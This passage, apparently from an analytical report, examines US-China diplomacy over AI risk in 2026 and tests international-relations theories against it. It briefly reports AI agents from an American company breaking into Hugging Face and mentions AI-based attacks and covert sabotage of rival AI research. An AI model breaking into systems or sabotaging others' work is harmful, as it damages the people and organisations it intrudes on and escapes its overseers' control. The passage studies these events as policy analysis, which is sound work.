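Some of these countries have joined an American group. On 15 November the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and infrastructure with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration does not name China, but it refers to "hostile actors" who might acquire sensitive technology. One of five proposed working groups would deal with AI security and resilience (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). A Chinese spokeswoman replied that AI was a "shared asset of humanity" and that countries should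 not form exclusive groups. China has been courting other governments with free, open-source AI models (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

Membership gives the partners some influence over the supply of chips and minerals, but so far the group has used that influence to protect the American side's lead, not to make that side more careful. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, did not sign, though either could do more to slow AI development than most of the countries that did.

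Other governments have worked through the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a yearly dialogue where governments can discuss how to govern AI and a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the technology. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

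The panel could advise governments on AI as expert panels advised the parties to the Montreal Protocol, except that it has no treaty to inform. If China and the United States distrust each other's experts, the panel could still be useful, though American opposition makes that less likely.

On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the Security Council about the dangers of AI. Unlike the panel and the dialogue, the council can pass binding measures. But the United States has a veto, and Trump had rejected global control of AI the day before. Smaller states can probably do more by requiring companies to report incidents in their own markets than by waiting for the council to act.

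### What the alarms changed

The best evidence that warnings mattered is that the Trump administration changed its behaviour within a year, although the president and the rival stayed the same. In 2025 it saw no need for talks with China about AI risks. After Mythos it began exploring an emergency channel, and after the July attack it proposed one for such incidents.

Trump and Xi also had a trade truce to protect and met three times in 2026, which gave officials a reason to look for something they could agree on. Technology failures at home had become a political problem for Trump. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. The two governments had also reached the 2024 accord on nuclear weapons without an accident to prompt them. Alarm probably put AI on the agenda in 2026, but it had much less effect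 on what they were willing to give up.

One reason is that the American and Chinese governments can each blame the other country's laboratories. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company, so a Chinese official could conclude that the Americans should be more careful. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks came from "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

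No deaths have been reported from the 2026 incidents. A worse accident might persuade governments to accept real limits on AI, or it might convince one government that another had attacked it. The record so far cannot show which is more likely.

### How the four views explain the record

Realists can explain most of this record. The United States tightened its chip controls three or four days before its president talked to Xi about AI safety, and China asked for cooperation that would burden the leader more than the follower. Agreeing to a hotline put neither country at a disadvantage, so worry about relative gains did not prevent it. Realists would have more trouble explaining an exchange of testing methods, which could help China improve its models, but nobody has confirmed that one has begun. They would be wrong if both governments accepted burdensome limits on their own most advanced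 AI while each still thought it could win. A treaty that mainly restrained other countries would not count as evidence against them, since the superpowers agreed to one in 1968, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The record gives less support to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Its supporters expect rivals to threaten sabotage once AI systems take over AI research. Chinese experts believe this takeover has begun to some degree, and they responded in public by asking for incident reports. It is too early to reject the idea, because AI research is not yet fully automated and covert sabotage would not show up in public statements. If a company openly handed all its research to AI and no foreign government tried to stop it, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

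Institutionalists would expect rivals to start by sharing information, which demands little of either side, and to link AI to issues on which they already bargain, and both happened. China's patience over the chip rule also looks like the measured response that Axelrod recommends, though Beijing had its own reasons for calm before a party congress in 2027. The apparent lack of a follow-up meeting in November is a bad sign for this view, which depends on repeated dealings. The next serious incident that crosses a border will be a better test. If the two governments have a working channel and don't use it, or if years of exchanges produce no limit that either can verify, institutionalists will have overestimated how much talks can achieve.

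Independent states declined to restrain themselves, as one-worldists would expect. The record gives less support to their solution, an authority above states, since the government with the strongest AI companies rejected even weak global rules. If the United States and China kept a verified limit on superintelligence through a severe crisis, for example over Taiwan, without such an authority, that would be strong evidence against the one-worldist view. A few years without a crisis would provide little evidence, because one-worldists expect such agreements to fail eventually rather than at once.

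Sears's theory fits what the leaders said. Trump feared that AI might be "too super" but also said that whoever won at AI would win. In 2026 his policy mostly followed the second belief. Xi spoke of human control and common security while his advisers put development first. Two of the theory's three conditions may be changing. The balance between domestic groups is shifting because the heads of leading AI companies now ask for a slower pace, and leaders take the danger more seriously than they did in 2025. The third condition, the distribution of power, still favours the national narrative because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

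A realist would answer that both leaders talk about humanity when they don't have to give anything up. The two explanations would lead to different predictions if Trump and Xi both said publicly, and believed privately, that AI threatened everyone more than either country threatened the other. Sears would then expect them to accept limits. If they kept racing, he would have been wrong about what was holding them back.
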